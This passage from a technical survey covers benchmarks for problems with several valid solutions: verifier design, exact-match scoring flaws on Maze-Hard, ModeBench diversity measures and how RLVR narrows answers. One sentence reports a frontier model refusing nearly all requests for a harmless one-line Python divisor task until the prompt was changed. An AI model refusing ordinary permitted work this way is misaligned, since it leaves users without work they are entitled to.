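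There is some evidence that larger language models also become more alike. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the probabilities that models trained from different seeds gave to the next word or word fragment. During training, the models first became more similar and then diverged. The larger models slowly converged again, but the smaller ones did not. Agreement was stronger for frequent words than for rare ones. So a large model may depend less on its random seed than the small networks in many of these experiments, particularly where it has seen plenty of data.

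### What the learner would have chosen

Success on a task that leaves only one possible rule is good evidence for how a model will behave wherever that rule applies. But it is weak evidence of which rule the model would have learned if several had fit the training data. Consider two linear learners, one that prefers rules with the fewest terms and one that prefers rules with the most. Given the labels of 100, 010 and 001 in the table above, both learn x₁ + x₃ and are right on all eight inputs, so their scores don't distinguish them. Without the label of 001, the first learns x₁ and the second still learns x₁ + x₃.

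Langosco and colleagues saw such a preference in another maze experiment. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 cases, not counting those in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. The agent evidently gave more weight to colour than to shape. Its success in the training mazes couldn't have shown this, because the goal there was always both yellow and a diagonal line. Choosing the gem wasn't a mistake in itself, since the training reward didn't specify whether colour or shape mattered.

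Language models that write code show preferences of this kind when a request has several reasonable readings. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026), researchers gave such models incomplete descriptions of short programming tasks from the MBPP benchmark and asked for ten programs per task. All ten programs behaved the same way on 50.3% to 73.0% of the tasks, depending on the model. The models often settled on one reading without indicating that others were possible. A complete description would have hidden this preference because it allows only one reading.

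## How to build tests with several valid solutions

A test with several valid answers per problem takes more preparation than one with a single answer per problem. The builder needs a program that recognises every valid answer, and has to find out how many valid answers each problem has. To interpret a difference in scores, the builder also needs single-solution problems that are similar in other respects.

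### Choosing a domain and writing the verifier

The best domains are those where a program can check an answer quickly and exactly, even if finding one takes a long time. Sudoku, N-Queens and graph colouring all qualify, because a program needs only their rules to check whether an answer is valid.

For a shortest-path problem, the verifier also needs the shortest possible length, which an ordinary search algorithm can compute. It then accepts any unbroken path of that length. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), a set of 44 automatically generated tasks for language models, uses the same idea for a problem about multiplying a chain of matrices with the fewest scalar multiplications. It computes that minimum and checks that the claimed number equals it.

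The builder also has to decide how to score an answer that alters part of the question. On the N-Queens boards in *Energy-Based Reasoners*, an answer counts only if it keeps the given queens. In *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) instead copy a maze's walls, start and goal from the input into the model's output before checking it, so mistakes in reproducing the question don't affect their scores. Either choice is defensible, but the same model can score differently depending on which is used.

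A verifier needs testing too. The two-solution 4×4 Sudoku discussed earlier has six blank cells, so the builder can run the verifier on all 4⁶ = 4,096 ways to fill them and check that it accepts exactly two. On larger problems, the builder can check that the verifier accepts every solution a solver has listed and rejects copies with one cell changed.

### Generating problems and counting their solutions

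Removing a clue never reduces the number of solutions, because every old solution still fits. A builder can therefore start from a puzzle with one solution and remove clues until a second solution appears. Removing a constraint, such as an edge in a graph-colouring problem, works the same way.

A solver can count the solutions by continuing the uniqueness check described earlier until it finds no more. The count can be very large (an empty 9×9 Sudoku has about 6.7 × 10²¹ solutions), so the builder needs to set a limit at which the solver stops counting.

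The builder must also define when two solutions are different. Swapping red and blue throughout a graph colouring gives another valid colouring, but the nodes are still grouped in the same way. *Energy-Based Reasoners* treats such colourings as one solution in its graph-colouring data. Counting them separately would turn each colouring that uses three colours into six solutions.

Srivastava and colleagues run a solver on each generated problem before they give it to a model. They skip problems without a solution. If a problem has several solutions, they list them all and accept any of them. They do this for N-Queens boards from 4×4 to 12×12, and also for simple tasks such as finding the most frequent number in a list, where 3, 3, 7, 7, 9 has two correct answers. Scoring doesn't strictly require the full list, which has 14,200 solutions for an empty 12×12 board, because a verifier can apply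 the rules directly. But the list shows how many solutions there are and can be used to check the verifier independently.

If models will also train on these problems, the builder has to split the data into training and test sets by problem, not by solution. Baek and colleagues' 8×8 N-Queens dataset contains 8,464 pairs of a partial board and a solution, but only 5,148 distinct partial boards. A random split of the pairs could put the same board in both sets with different solutions. *Energy-Based Reasoners* describes a split by board, with 4,376 for training and 772 for testing. A stricter split would also keep a board's rotations and mirror images in the same set as the board.

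### Matching the two kinds of problem

Removing clues from a Sudoku can increase the number of solutions, but it also leaves more cells to fill in. Nandwani and colleagues therefore matched their two kinds of Sudoku by number of clues.

A puzzle with several solutions can closely match one with a unique solution. Both versions of the 4×4 Sudoku have ten clues in the same ten cells, but the grid has two solutions when the last clue is a 1 and only one when it is a 3.

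In some domains, a test builder can't vary the number of solutions while keeping the number of clues fixed. In the n-queens puzzle on a 5×5 board, one given queen always leaves two solutions, while two given queens leave one solution or none. Because the number of clues and the number of solutions change together, data from this board can't separate their effects. A builder would need a larger board, where the same number of given queens can leave different numbers of solutions.

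Matched pairs are easier to build with mazes. If a maze has exactly two shortest paths, adding a wall on a cell that only one of them uses leaves one shortest path, and adding it on a cell that neither uses leaves both. The two resulting mazes have the same size, number of walls and shortest path length.

Search effort is harder to match, partly because a puzzle with several solutions requires a guess, since deduction can't settle a cell that has two correct values. The 4×4 grid that ends in 1 requires a guess for this reason, while simple deductions complete the grid that ends in 3. Neither grid requires a solver to undo a wrong guess, so the number of wrong guesses is a fairer measure than the total number of guesses. On harder puzzles, this number depends on the order in which the solver tries its options, so the builder can run the solver many times in random order and match puzzles on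 the average. The count should stop when the solver finds one valid solution, because the model doesn't have to prove that no others exist.

Problems with more solutions are usually easier to solve by search, so this kind of matching pairs hard single-solution problems with multi-solution problems that are unusually hard for their kind. If test builders report results for both the matched problems and the full set, readers can see how much this selection affects the results.

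### Chance rates and other baselines

Researchers should report accuracy separately for each number of solutions, or for ranges such as two, three to five, and six to twenty. Each group needs many problems, because even with 100 problems and 80% accuracy, the margin of error is about eight points. Pencil Puzzle Bench has 15 official evaluation puzzles per variety, so one puzzle changes the score by 6.67 points. Shi and colleagues therefore added 100 puzzles to each of three varieties and 50 to a fourth.

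Each accuracy also needs a chance rate beside it. If a guesser picks at random from N(x) possible answers to problem x, it succeeds with probability

chance(x) = |S(x)| ÷ N(x)

where |S(x)| is the number of valid solutions. In the matched 4×4 Sudokus, a guesser that fills the six blanks with random digits has a chance of 1 in 4,096 on the single-solution grid and 2 in 4,096 on the other. With the same number of possible answers, the chance rate is proportional to the number of solutions.

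If puzzles are not matched on the number of given queens, a puzzle with two solutions can be harder to guess than a puzzle with one. On a 5×5 board with one given queen, a guesser that puts the other four queens in different rows and columns has 4! = 24 options. Two of them are correct, so the chance rate is 8.3%. With two given queens, there are only 3! = 6 options and one is correct, which raises the chance rate to 16.7%.

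A common correction rescales accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1:

corrected accuracy = (accuracy − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

A solver with 60% accuracy on both boards would have a corrected accuracy of 56.4% with one given queen and 52.0% with two. The correction assumes that a solver either knows the answer or guesses blindly, which is rarely true. On a 9×9 Sudoku, blind guessing almost never works, even with 50 solutions, so the correction changes almost nothing. But a solver that reasons a little and then guesses may benefit greatly from the extra solutions.

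A better baseline in such cases is a simple procedure that never corrects its mistakes. With a queen at row 1 of column 1, the procedure could work from left to right, placing each new queen on a random square that no other queen attacks. In column 2, rows 3, 4 and 5 are free. Rows 3 and 4 each lead to one of the two solutions, while row 5 leads to a dead end. The procedure therefore succeeds two times in three, eight times as often as blind guessing, so a model with 67% accuracy on this board would do no better than the procedure.

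This baseline could also test the earlier suggestion that the diffusion-trained network scores highly on multi-solution Sudokus because almost any careful way of filling them in succeeds.

The builder should also state whether the model or the verifier picks the final answer when a model produces several candidates. Shi and colleagues scored models both ways. On the maze collection Maze-Hard, a recursive design called Attractor Models scored 80.7% when the verifier picked a valid candidate if there was one, and 53.6% when the model picked. Both scores count any shortest path as correct.

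### What a stored answer does to the score

Suppose a test uses the 5×5 board with one given queen, but stores only 1-3-5-2-4 as the reference answer. A solver that always finds both solutions and returns one at random scores 100% with a verifier and 50% by exact match. The table compares this solver with others.

| Solver | Two solutions, verifier | Two solutions, exact match | One solution, either method |
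|---|---|---|---|
| Random placement in different rows | 8.3% | 4.2% | 16.7% |
| Left to right without backtracking | 66.7% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Full search, random choice | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Full search, always 1-4-2-5-3 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The single-solution board has queens in rows 1 and 3 of the first two columns. On the two-solution board, exact-match scoring ranks the solver without backtracking above a perfect solver that returns the other correct solution, because only one of the two matches the reference.

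If a task has k solutions and is scored by exact match with one reference solution, a perfect solver that chooses at random is marked correct with probability 1/k. Its score falls from 100% to 50% to 33% as the number of solutions rises from one to three. A researcher could easily mistake this drop for an inability to solve tasks with several solutions.

Comparing each answer with a single stored target can mark many valid answers wrong. In the 8×8 N-Queens data, a partial board with k solutions appears in k examples, each with a different solution as its target, so any valid answer matches exactly one of them. A perfect solver would average one match per board, or 5,148 matches in 8,464 examples, a score of 60.8%. On the 10×10 data, with 43,420 boards and 126,700 examples, it would score only 34.3%. Baek and colleagues scored answers by the rules of the puzzle, so their results don't have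 this ceiling.

### Maze-Hard and Maze-Unique

Maze-Hard has 1,000 training and 1,000 test mazes on 30×30 grids, and the task is to find a shortest path. Most of the mazes have more than one shortest path (Huang, Geng and Kolter, 2026, *Equilibrium Reasoners*), but the dataset stores only one per maze. Wang and colleagues used Maze-Hard to test HRM, and many later papers adopted exact match as the measure.

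Several studies have since scored the same outputs by both exact match and validity. In *Energy-Based Reasoners*, the model's paths matched the stored path in 87.37% of the mazes and were valid shortest paths in 94.07%, so more than half of the paths that failed exact match were correct. *Loopholing All the Way* (2026) reports a larger gap for another model, which found a valid path in 77.7% of the mazes but matched the stored path in at most 58.3%. In one example from that paper, the model's path and the stored path both take 70 moves.

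The stored paths, however, seem to follow one fixed convention. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) describes a planner that spreads activity through the maze from one end and then traces a path back. Its only fitted settings, chosen on the training mazes, are the end from which it starts and the order in which it tries directions when there is a tie. With these settings, it reproduced the stored path in all 1,000 test mazes.

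Exact match on Maze-Hard therefore measures both whether a model finds a shortest path and whether it reproduces the convention. A model can learn the convention from the training mazes, which explains how scores can be far higher than a random choice among shortest paths would allow. But a solver without access to those mazes has no way to determine the convention.

Huang and colleagues built Maze-Unique to remove the ambiguity. They generated mazes without loops, so only one route connects any two cells. For each maze they drew pairs of start and goal cells, kept those a suitable distance apart, and removed duplicates across the training and test sets. The shortest paths average 119.75 steps, slightly more than the 113.79 in Maze-Hard.

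But Maze-Unique also changes the task. Without loops, any route that doesn't revisit a cell is the shortest, so a solver never has to compare lengths. It can find the correct path by elimination, repeatedly filling in dead ends until only the route from start to goal remains. On a maze with loops, this procedure may leave several routes of different lengths and no way to choose between them.

Maze-Unique is also easier than Maze-Hard for ordinary models. Huang and colleagues shrank their networks because larger ones came close to a perfect score, and their reduced TRM reached 44.9%. Three TRMs that Shi and colleagues trained at the usual size scored 100.0%, 100.0% and 99.8%. In the same study, three TRMs averaged 91.6% on Maze-Hard, even though any shortest path counted as correct. The absence of loops in Maze-Unique is a plausible reason, but neither study tested this.

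Huang and colleagues found that models trained on Maze-Unique improved when they ran for more steps, while models trained on Maze-Hard stayed level or got slightly worse. They blamed the conflict between several correct paths and one training target. Exact-match scoring could have produced a similar pattern, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Shi and colleagues saw the pattern with rule-based scoring too. When TRM ran for 6,400 steps and picked its own best answer, its accuracy rose from 86.0% to 98.1% on Sudoku-Extreme but fell from 91.6% to 85.1% on Maze-Hard.

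The two collections differ in so many ways that comparing them can't isolate the effect of having several solutions. Adding a single wall to the same maze in different places, as described above, would be a better test.

Mazes with several shortest paths can also show which valid answers a solver prefers. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) uses such mazes to compare the paths that people and AI models choose. It describes each shortest path by its number of turns, its overlap with the other paths and how close it stays to the goal.

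### Checking the output of classical algorithms

In neural algorithmic reasoning, researchers train networks to imitate classical algorithms. The field's standard benchmark, CLRS, breaks ties by a fixed rule, so it stores only one output per problem. Kujawa, Poole and colleagues instead broke ties at random and ran each algorithm 20 times per graph (*Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Multiple Correct Solutions*, 2024). They trained networks to predict how often each vertex had each possible parent, meaning the vertex before it on the route from the start. They then drew complete solutions from these predictions and counted each as valid if the randomised algorithm could have produced it.

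One of their algorithms was Bellman–Ford, which finds the shortest paths from a source to all other vertices. A solution is valid only if every path in it is shortest. A verifier can compute the true distances d and check for every vertex v other than the source, with parent p, that

d(p) + length of the edge from p to v = d(v)

This check works if all edges have positive lengths. If two vertices at the same distance share an edge of length zero, each could be listed as the other's parent. Both would pass, although following the parents from either one would never lead back to the source.

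The other algorithm was depth-first search, which follows one branch of a graph as far as it can before it turns back. Here the verifier has to check the choices of parent together. Take a triangle with vertices 0, 1 and 2 and a search that starts at 0. If the search visits 1 first, it reaches 2 from there, so the parent of 1 is 0 and the parent of 2 is 1. If it visits 2 first, the parent of 2 is 0 and the parent of 1 is 2. Making 0 the parent of both 1 and 2 is wrong, even though each choice occurs in a valid solution.

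For a connected graph with two-way edges, the textbook rule is that a search tree is valid exactly when every edge of the graph joins a vertex to one of its ancestors in the tree. The wrong answer breaks this rule because the edge between 1 and 2 joins two siblings. Kujawa and colleagues wrote a new checking algorithm for their version of the problem. They also required the search to restart at the lowest-numbered unvisited vertex whenever it ran out of edges, which reduced the computation needed for checking.

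Earlier work often gave partial credit for each vertex whose parent matched the stored solution. In the triangle, an invalid answer can then score higher than a valid one. If the stored solution visits 1 first, the other valid solution matches it only at the start vertex, which by convention is its own parent, and scores 1 out of 3. The invalid answer scores 2 out of 3. Kujawa and colleagues instead counted only complete, valid solutions, which is a much stricter measure. On a graph with 64 vertices, a network that got each parent right 92% of the time, with independent errors, would produce a fully correct solution only about 0.5% of the time.

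A test builder should record whether the choices in a problem are linked, as well as how many solutions there are. Kujawa and colleagues sampled solutions from the correct parent frequencies, without using a network. For Bellman–Ford, every solution was valid at every graph size, but for depth-first search on 16 vertices, at most 18% were valid. When edge lengths are positive, each vertex in a shortest-path problem can take any of its suitable parents, whichever parents the other vertices have. The choices in a depth-first search depend on one another. A network that predicts each part separately can therefore do well on the first kind of problem and badly on the second, even if both have many solutions.

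The trained networks produced valid Bellman–Ford solutions for all graphs with 5 vertices, 91% to 98% of those with 16, and 38% to 56% of those with 64, depending on how the researchers sampled the solutions. The number of solutions rose with graph size, so this decline doesn't show that having more solutions was the problem. Five samples always gave the same solution on the smallest graphs, probably because there was only one, and almost always gave different solutions on the largest. The 64-vertex graphs were also much larger than any the networks trained on, which had at most 16 vertices.

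### Answers that are expensive to check

Some mathematics problems ask for an object with a certain property, such as a set of numbers or an arrangement of points, and many different objects may qualify. Checking an answer is quick if a program can test the required conditions one by one, but it can take a very long time if the property is that something does not exist. To confirm that a network of 1,000 people contains no group of 20 who all know one another, a verifier may have to rule out an enormous number of groups. Proving that an answer is the best possible can be just as hard. A test that asks for a delivery route under 500 kilometres, instead of the shortest route, avoids this difficulty because the verifier can simply add up the distances.

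Problems that ask for a construction that works for every size are harder still to check, because a program can test only some sizes and a full check would need a proof. For example, one rule for N-Queens places each new queen in the next column, two rows below the last, wrapping around to the top when it runs off the board. It gives valid solutions on boards of size 5, 7, 11 and 13. A verifier that tested only these sizes would accept it as a general construction, but the rule fails whenever the size is divisible by 2 or 3.

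Many different programs can do the same job, and no method can decide for every program whether it meets its specification. Test suites therefore run a program on selected inputs and check the results.

A badly designed test suite can reject correct solutions and accept incorrect ones. Suppose the task is to write a function that returns any shortest route between two towns. A test that requires the exact route returned by the test builder's own program will reject correct functions that return a different route of the same length. If every road in the tests has the same length, the suite will also accept a function that minimises the number of roads and ignores their lengths.

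Programming contests often use a checker for tasks with several valid answers. The checker is a program that reads the input and the contestant's output and applies the rules of the task. For the route function, it would add up the road lengths in the returned route and compare the total with the shortest distance. To catch more wrong programs, the test builder can generate many small random maps and find the shortest distance for each by trying every route.

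### Measuring verifier errors

A verifier can reject right answers or accept wrong ones. If a model's true accuracy is t, the verifier rejects a share r of its right answers and accepts a share a of its wrong ones, the measured accuracy is

measured accuracy = t(1 − r) + (1 − t)a

If a checker rejects 10% of right answers (r) and accepts 5% of wrong ones (a), a model with a true accuracy of 90% would score 81.5%. A model with a true accuracy of 5% would score 9.25%, and more than half of its accepted answers would be wrong. As models become more accurate, rejecting right answers therefore matters more and accepting wrong ones matters less.

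A verifier that accepts some wrong answers is a bigger problem when it also selects among many attempts. If it has an independent 1% chance of accepting each wrong answer, it has a 63% chance of accepting at least one of 100 wrong answers.

The equation gives t if r and a are known, but these rates depend on the model as well as the verifier. In the 5-Queens example, exact match accepts every answer from a solver that always returns the stored solution and rejects every answer from a solver that always returns the other one. An audit of one model's answers may therefore not apply to another. For each model, the builder needs to check a sample of rejected answers and a separate sample of accepted ones, by hand or with an independently written program.

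## Finding one valid solution and finding many

The queens puzzle on an empty 5×5 board has ten solutions, and a solver can do well in three ways. It can return one valid board, find all ten over repeated attempts, or return all ten about equally often. A program that always answers 1-3-5-2-4 does only the first. Another program might give that answer 91% of the time and each of the other nine 1% of the time. It would eventually find all ten, though very unevenly, and in 100 attempts it would find between six and seven on average.

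A general procedure, as defined earlier, needs to find only one valid solution. But training can make a language model more accurate while making its outputs less varied, and such a model may have lost something that a claim of generality should include.

### Solution modes in ModeBench

*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (D'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, October 2026) introduces ModeBench, a benchmark with five domains, each with five levels of difficulty. Its verifier checks whether each output is correct and, if so, identifies its solution mode, which is a class of correct outputs that the verifier treats as the same solution.

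| Domain | Task | Outputs share a mode if they have | Known modes per problem (Level 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | Complete a partly coloured graph | the same colours | 6.3 |
| Countdown | Combine given numbers to reach a target | the same calculation, apart from swaps such as 3 + 6 and 6 + 3 | 4.5 |
| Python | Write a one-line function that returns a divisor of each of four numbers, other than 1 and the number itself | the same four divisors | 229 |
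| MathIR | Solve an equation with steps from a menu | the same sequence of equations | 5 |
| PantryPlan | Choose ingredients that meet nutritional limits | the same ingredients | 18 |

Different modes are different answers in Graph and PantryPlan, but different routes to the same answer in Countdown and MathIR. One MathIR problem is x/2 − 9 = −1. A model can add 9 to both sides and then double them, or double first to get x − 18 = −2 and then add 18. Both routes give x = 16, but the model has to submit its steps, so the verifier can tell the routes apart. If the model had to submit only x, the problem would have a single answer. Diversity on such problems can only mean different routes, as *MS-TTRL* (2026) points out.

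Python falls between these cases, because its modes depend on what a program returns, not how it is written. For the inputs 18, 82, 91 and 93, there are 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 possible sets of divisors.

ModeBench does not measure the diversity of a model's own reasoning, because the submitted steps may not match the computation inside the model. The mode counts also depend on which solutions the verifier treats as the same. When d'Aliberti and colleagues counted the two members of each factor pair as one mode, such as 2 and 9 for 18, the gap between two training methods on Level-2 Python problems shrank from 0.43 modes per problem to 0.08.

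### Three measures

Let P be the probability that one attempt at a problem is correct, and let q_c be the share of correct attempts that belong to mode c. ModeBench uses three measures:

pass@K = 1 − (1 − P)^K

distinct@K = Σ_c [1 − (1 − P q_c)^K]

PCMD = 1 − Σ_c q_c²

Pass@K is the probability that at least one of K attempts is correct. Distinct@K is the expected number of different correct modes in K attempts, and dividing it by the number of valid modes gives the expected coverage. Pairwise correct-mode diversity (PCMD) is the probability that two randomly chosen correct answers belong to different modes.

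If a model gives eight correct answers, seven in one mode and one in another, PCMD is 1 − (7/8)² − (1/8)² = 0.22. If the eight answers are split evenly over four modes, PCMD is 1 − 4 × (1/4)² = 0.75. To estimate PCMD from a sample, d'Aliberti and colleagues count only pairs of separate answers, because an answer always matches itself. This raises the two values to 0.25 and 0.86.

PCMD is useful because the other two measures rise with accuracy. One model might be right 20% of the time, with its correct answers spread evenly over four modes, while another is always right but gives one solution 90% of the time and a second solution 10% of the time. In eight attempts, the second model finds more modes on average (1.57 against 1.35) and has a higher pass@8 (100% against 83%). Only PCMD shows that the first model's correct answers are more varied (0.75 against 0.18).

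The formula for pass@K contains P but none of the mode shares, so for a single problem pass@K can't be the "direct proxy for solution diversity" that *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) calls it.

PCMD is also limited, because it does not account for how many solutions a problem has. A model that alternates between two solutions has a PCMD of 0.5, whether the problem has two solutions or two hundred.

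### Accurate models with narrow answers

D'Aliberti and colleagues tested seven frontier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, on Levels 1 to 3. With formatting errors corrected, the models answered 99.1% of the questions correctly, but their mean PCMD, which measures variety among correct answers, was only 0.232. Among models with under 2 billion parameters, the highest PCMD was 0.570, from a model that answered only 27.3% of its questions correctly, so variety among correct answers does not indicate that a model solves the questions well.

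Accuracy was high except in Python, where Claude Opus 5 refused 2,045 of 2,048 requests on Levels 2 and 3. It solved almost all of the same problems after the researchers changed the prompt.

The narrowness is clearest in graph colouring. On 128 Level-3 problems, all 1,024 of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were valid, but eight attempts at a problem produced only 1.16 different colourings on average. Two answers to the same problem matched 95.1% of the time, compared with about 19% for uniformly random choices. More attempts added few new colourings, with 512 attempts at each of 32 of these problems producing an average of 1.72. On Level-3 Python problems, which had about 355 modes each, 512 attempts found an average of 1.34 modes.

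Part of this comes from the prompts, which all called for exactly one answer, so the models did not need to look for alternatives. The harder MathIR prompts also included hints about the order of operations. Without these hints, GPT-5.6 Sol produced about 0.9 more modes per eight correct answers.

People's solutions seem to vary much more than AI models' solutions. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* gave human participants 100 puzzles with three to eight solutions each, and gave the same puzzles to three AI models 100 times each. It measured spread by normalised entropy, which is 0 if every correct answer is the same and 1 if all solutions are equally common. The human average was 0.82, compared with 0.29 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.45 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0.48 for Claude Opus 4.8. On the Sudoku puzzles, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.02 and people scored 0.91.

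However, the human figure compares answers from different people, while each model's figure compares repeated answers from the same model. A person who solved the same puzzle 100 times might also favour one solution.

### How reinforcement learning narrows the answers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the correct ones more likely. D'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with three versions of RLVR on each of the five domains. PCMD fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 Python test problems in more than one way. After training with Dr. GRPO, one of the three versions, it did so for as few as 22.

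The reward is the same for every correct solution, but training favours the one the model already produces most often. Dr. GRPO samples a group of answers to a problem, here 16, and weights each answer by its reward minus the group's average reward. Suppose 12 answers give solution A, one gives solution B and three are wrong. The average reward is 13/16, so each correct answer gets a weight of 3/16. Twelve answers with this weight reinforce A and only one reinforces B, so A is even more likely to appear in the next group.

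D'Aliberti and colleagues analyse this feedback in a simplified model in which every solution has its own score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. If solution c has probability π_c, average training raises its score at a rate proportional to

π_c (1 − P)

The more common of two correct solutions always gets the larger increase, so the ratio between their probabilities grows. If one correct solution starts even slightly ahead of the others, it eventually gets all the probability. Once every answer is correct, P is 1 and the updates stop, so nothing restores the lost solutions.

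A rare solution is also hard to recover because training can only reinforce answers that the model produces. A solution with a probability of 1% appears in about 15% of groups of 16 answers, and one with a probability of 0.1% appears in fewer than 2%. In real networks, an update for one solution also changes the probabilities of others, but the simplified model still predicts the direction of the experimental results.

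Training can narrow the range of methods a model uses to solve a problem, even when the problem has only one correct final answer. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) found that training with GRPO, a closely related method, lowered three measures of diversity among correct solutions on all six mathematics benchmarks tested.

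RLVR is not the only cause. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) reported that the variety of a model's solutions began to collapse if training continued for too long. In *Many Solutions, One Answer*, Hou and Tang (2026) tested successive versions of Olmo 3 7B Think on puzzles with several solutions. After supervised training, before any reinforcement learning, the most frequent solution already made up 64% of valid answers. The later RLVR stage had no detectable effect on this share.

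### Replaying stored solutions

D'Aliberti and colleagues counteract the feedback by storing solutions the model has found. When a correct mode first appears for a training problem, they save one example of it, up to 16 modes per problem. They also regularly train the model to raise the probability of the saved examples, weighting each mode equally.

In the simplified model, replay changes the score of a stored solution b at a rate proportional to

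1/k − π_b

where k is the number of stored solutions. If the solution becomes rare, this push approaches 1/k, whereas the push from ordinary training approaches zero. A stored solution therefore can't disappear, even if the model no longer produces it by itself.

The table shows the effect on Qwen2.5-0.5B, averaged over the five domains. The test problems were different from those with stored solutions.

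| Training | pass@8 | PCMD |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | 44.4% | 0.004 |
| Dr. GRPO, replaying only the first solution found | 70.7% | 0.218 |
| Dr. GRPO, replaying all stored modes equally | 79.6% | 0.372 |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from remembering a single success. Ordinary training often provided little signal, because a group of answers is useful only if it contains both right and wrong ones, and only 1.5% of groups in Python did. Running ordinary training for 50% longer didn't help; pass@8 was 43.4% and PCMD was 0.013. Replay helped Qwen2.5-3B less, raising pass@8 by 28 points and PCMD by 0.13.

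Replay can only preserve solutions that the model has found. On benchmarks that check only the final answer, it stores just one example per problem, because the verifier does not distinguish between correct derivations.

### Does a general solver need alternatives?

A general procedure needs to find only one valid solution to a single instance, just as someone who needs a timetable usually needs only one that satisfies every constraint. By that standard, GPT-5.6 Sol's record on the graph problems is a complete success, and its lack of variety is not a fault. But a general procedure must also solve related instances, including some that rule out the solution it usually produces.

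Suppose a solver is given the 4×4 Sudoku with two solutions and always returns the one that starts with 1-2 in row 1. If someone writes a 2 in the first cell, the grid is still solvable, but only the other solution fits. A solver that works on every solvable 4×4 grid must now return that solution. One that had only stored a single solution for each original grid would fail. With suitable extra clues, a general solver must therefore be able to reach every solution of every 4×4 grid, even if it always gives the same answer to the same grid.

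Hou and Tang ran this kind of test on language models. In their main task, each of five entities takes a different one of five values, and a list of exclusions leaves two, four or six solutions. They asked each model 32 times and told it that any valid solution was acceptable. On puzzles with six solutions, the most frequent one made up 58–72% of valid answers, compared with 26% for uniformly random choices. Hou and Tang then added facts that left only one solution. On average, the models found it 95–100% of the time, even when they had rarely chosen it before.

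Success rates were lower on logic puzzles in ordinary language, at 77–100%. But with extra clues, the three main models reached the rare solutions about as often as the most common one, with differences of two percentage points or less. The models therefore usually gave one solution even though they could produce the others. The extra clues also made the puzzles easier, so the result doesn't show that the models had considered those alternatives when they first answered.

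*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) distinguishes between a model that never starts on a valid family of solutions and one that starts but makes a mistake on the way. Repeated sampling alone can't separate the two, because the solution is missing from the final answers in both cases.

So a model can be general without finding many solutions over repeated attempts or finding them equally often, unless the task is to list the solutions or sample them fairly. TRM is less general than GRAM, the model from Baek and colleagues, because it sometimes fails to return even one valid board, not because it gives a single fixed answer per instance.

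### When the favourite is ruled out

Having several valid solutions is most useful when a new constraint arrives after the model has answered. Suppose a model gives one solution with probability 7/8, and the new constraint excludes only that solution. Four independently sampled correct answers will then all be excluded 59% of the time. If the model gives four solutions equally often, this happens 0.4% of the time.

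D'Aliberti and colleagues tested this by removing an option from each problem, such as a colour or an ingredient, and checking whether any of four earlier correct answers still worked. In graph colouring, at least one still worked 20 percentage points more often for models trained with Dr. GRPO and replay than for those trained with Dr. GRPO alone. The gain was 8 to 10 points in Countdown, Python and PantryPlan, and almost zero in MathIR.

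A user who can state the new constraint can ask again, and Hou and Tang's results suggest that the model will often find another solution. A set of different answers is more useful when asking again is too slow, or when the user can't say in advance what is wrong with the first answer. For example, someone may reject a timetable only after noticing that it leaves no time for lunch.

A shared favourite can also be a problem when many people ask the same question. If two routes are equally short, sending every driver down the same one may cause a traffic jam. Using a different model may not help, since pairs of Hou and Tang's three main models had the same favourite on 63–81% of the entity puzzles, compared with about 30% expected from uniform choice.

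Simple changes to how a puzzle is presented can make a model's solutions more varied. Hou and Tang randomly relabelled the values and reordered the facts in each request, then translated the answers back. This raised the effective share of solutions in use by 28–39 percentage points and left accuracy almost unchanged. Asking the models to choose a solution at random changed that share by two points at most. A likely reason is that the models tend to report the first solution they reach, which depends partly on the puzzle's order.

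Narrowing matters more when a model's usual approach fails, because repeated attempts then repeat the failure and the model may miss a solution that works. On AMC23, a set of competition mathematics problems, d'Aliberti and colleagues found that Dr. GRPO reduced the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts from 87.5% to 76.7%. The share also fell on OlympiadBench, from 62.8% to 54.6%, but rose slightly on the Minerva benchmark. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a smaller effect for one trained model. Its single-attempt accuracy rose by 2.1 points, while its success rate over 64 attempts fell from 66.7% to 63.3%, which would be one problem in a set of 30.

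## How to tell which kind of procedure a model uses

Several procedures can produce the same answers on problems with a single solution. To narrow them down, a researcher can change the problems and check whether the model still succeeds wherever a general procedure would, or examine the steps behind its answers. The earlier Sudoku experiments used puzzles with more than one solution, which is the most direct test for a procedure that works only when the answer is forced. Other changes expose other limits, but any change can also make a model fail for reasons unrelated to its procedure, such as unfamiliar input or too little time.

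### Easier instances

Correctly filling in some blanks of a single-solution Sudoku makes the puzzle easier without changing its solution. A general procedure for Sudoku must therefore solve the easier version too.

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, ran this test on HRM. They took completed grids and blanked out one row or a single cell. A program with only the naked-single rule would solve all these puzzles, but HRM reached and kept the correct answer on only about 75% of them. In one example with a blank row, its answer was correct after the first two steps but then became wrong. In another, with a single blank cell, its answer was wrong at every step. HRM predicts all 81 cells instead of copying the given digits, so it can overwrite clues.

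Ren and Liu trace the failure to an assumption behind HRM's design. HRM repeatedly updates an internal state z, using the puzzle x and its weights θ. Once the state gives the right answer, further updates should leave it unchanged:

z* = F(z*, x; θ)

Mathematicians call such a state a fixed point. Wang and colleagues used this assumption to justify a cheap way of training. At a fixed point, the effect of the weights on the state is

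dz*/dθ = (I − J)⁻¹ ∂F/∂θ

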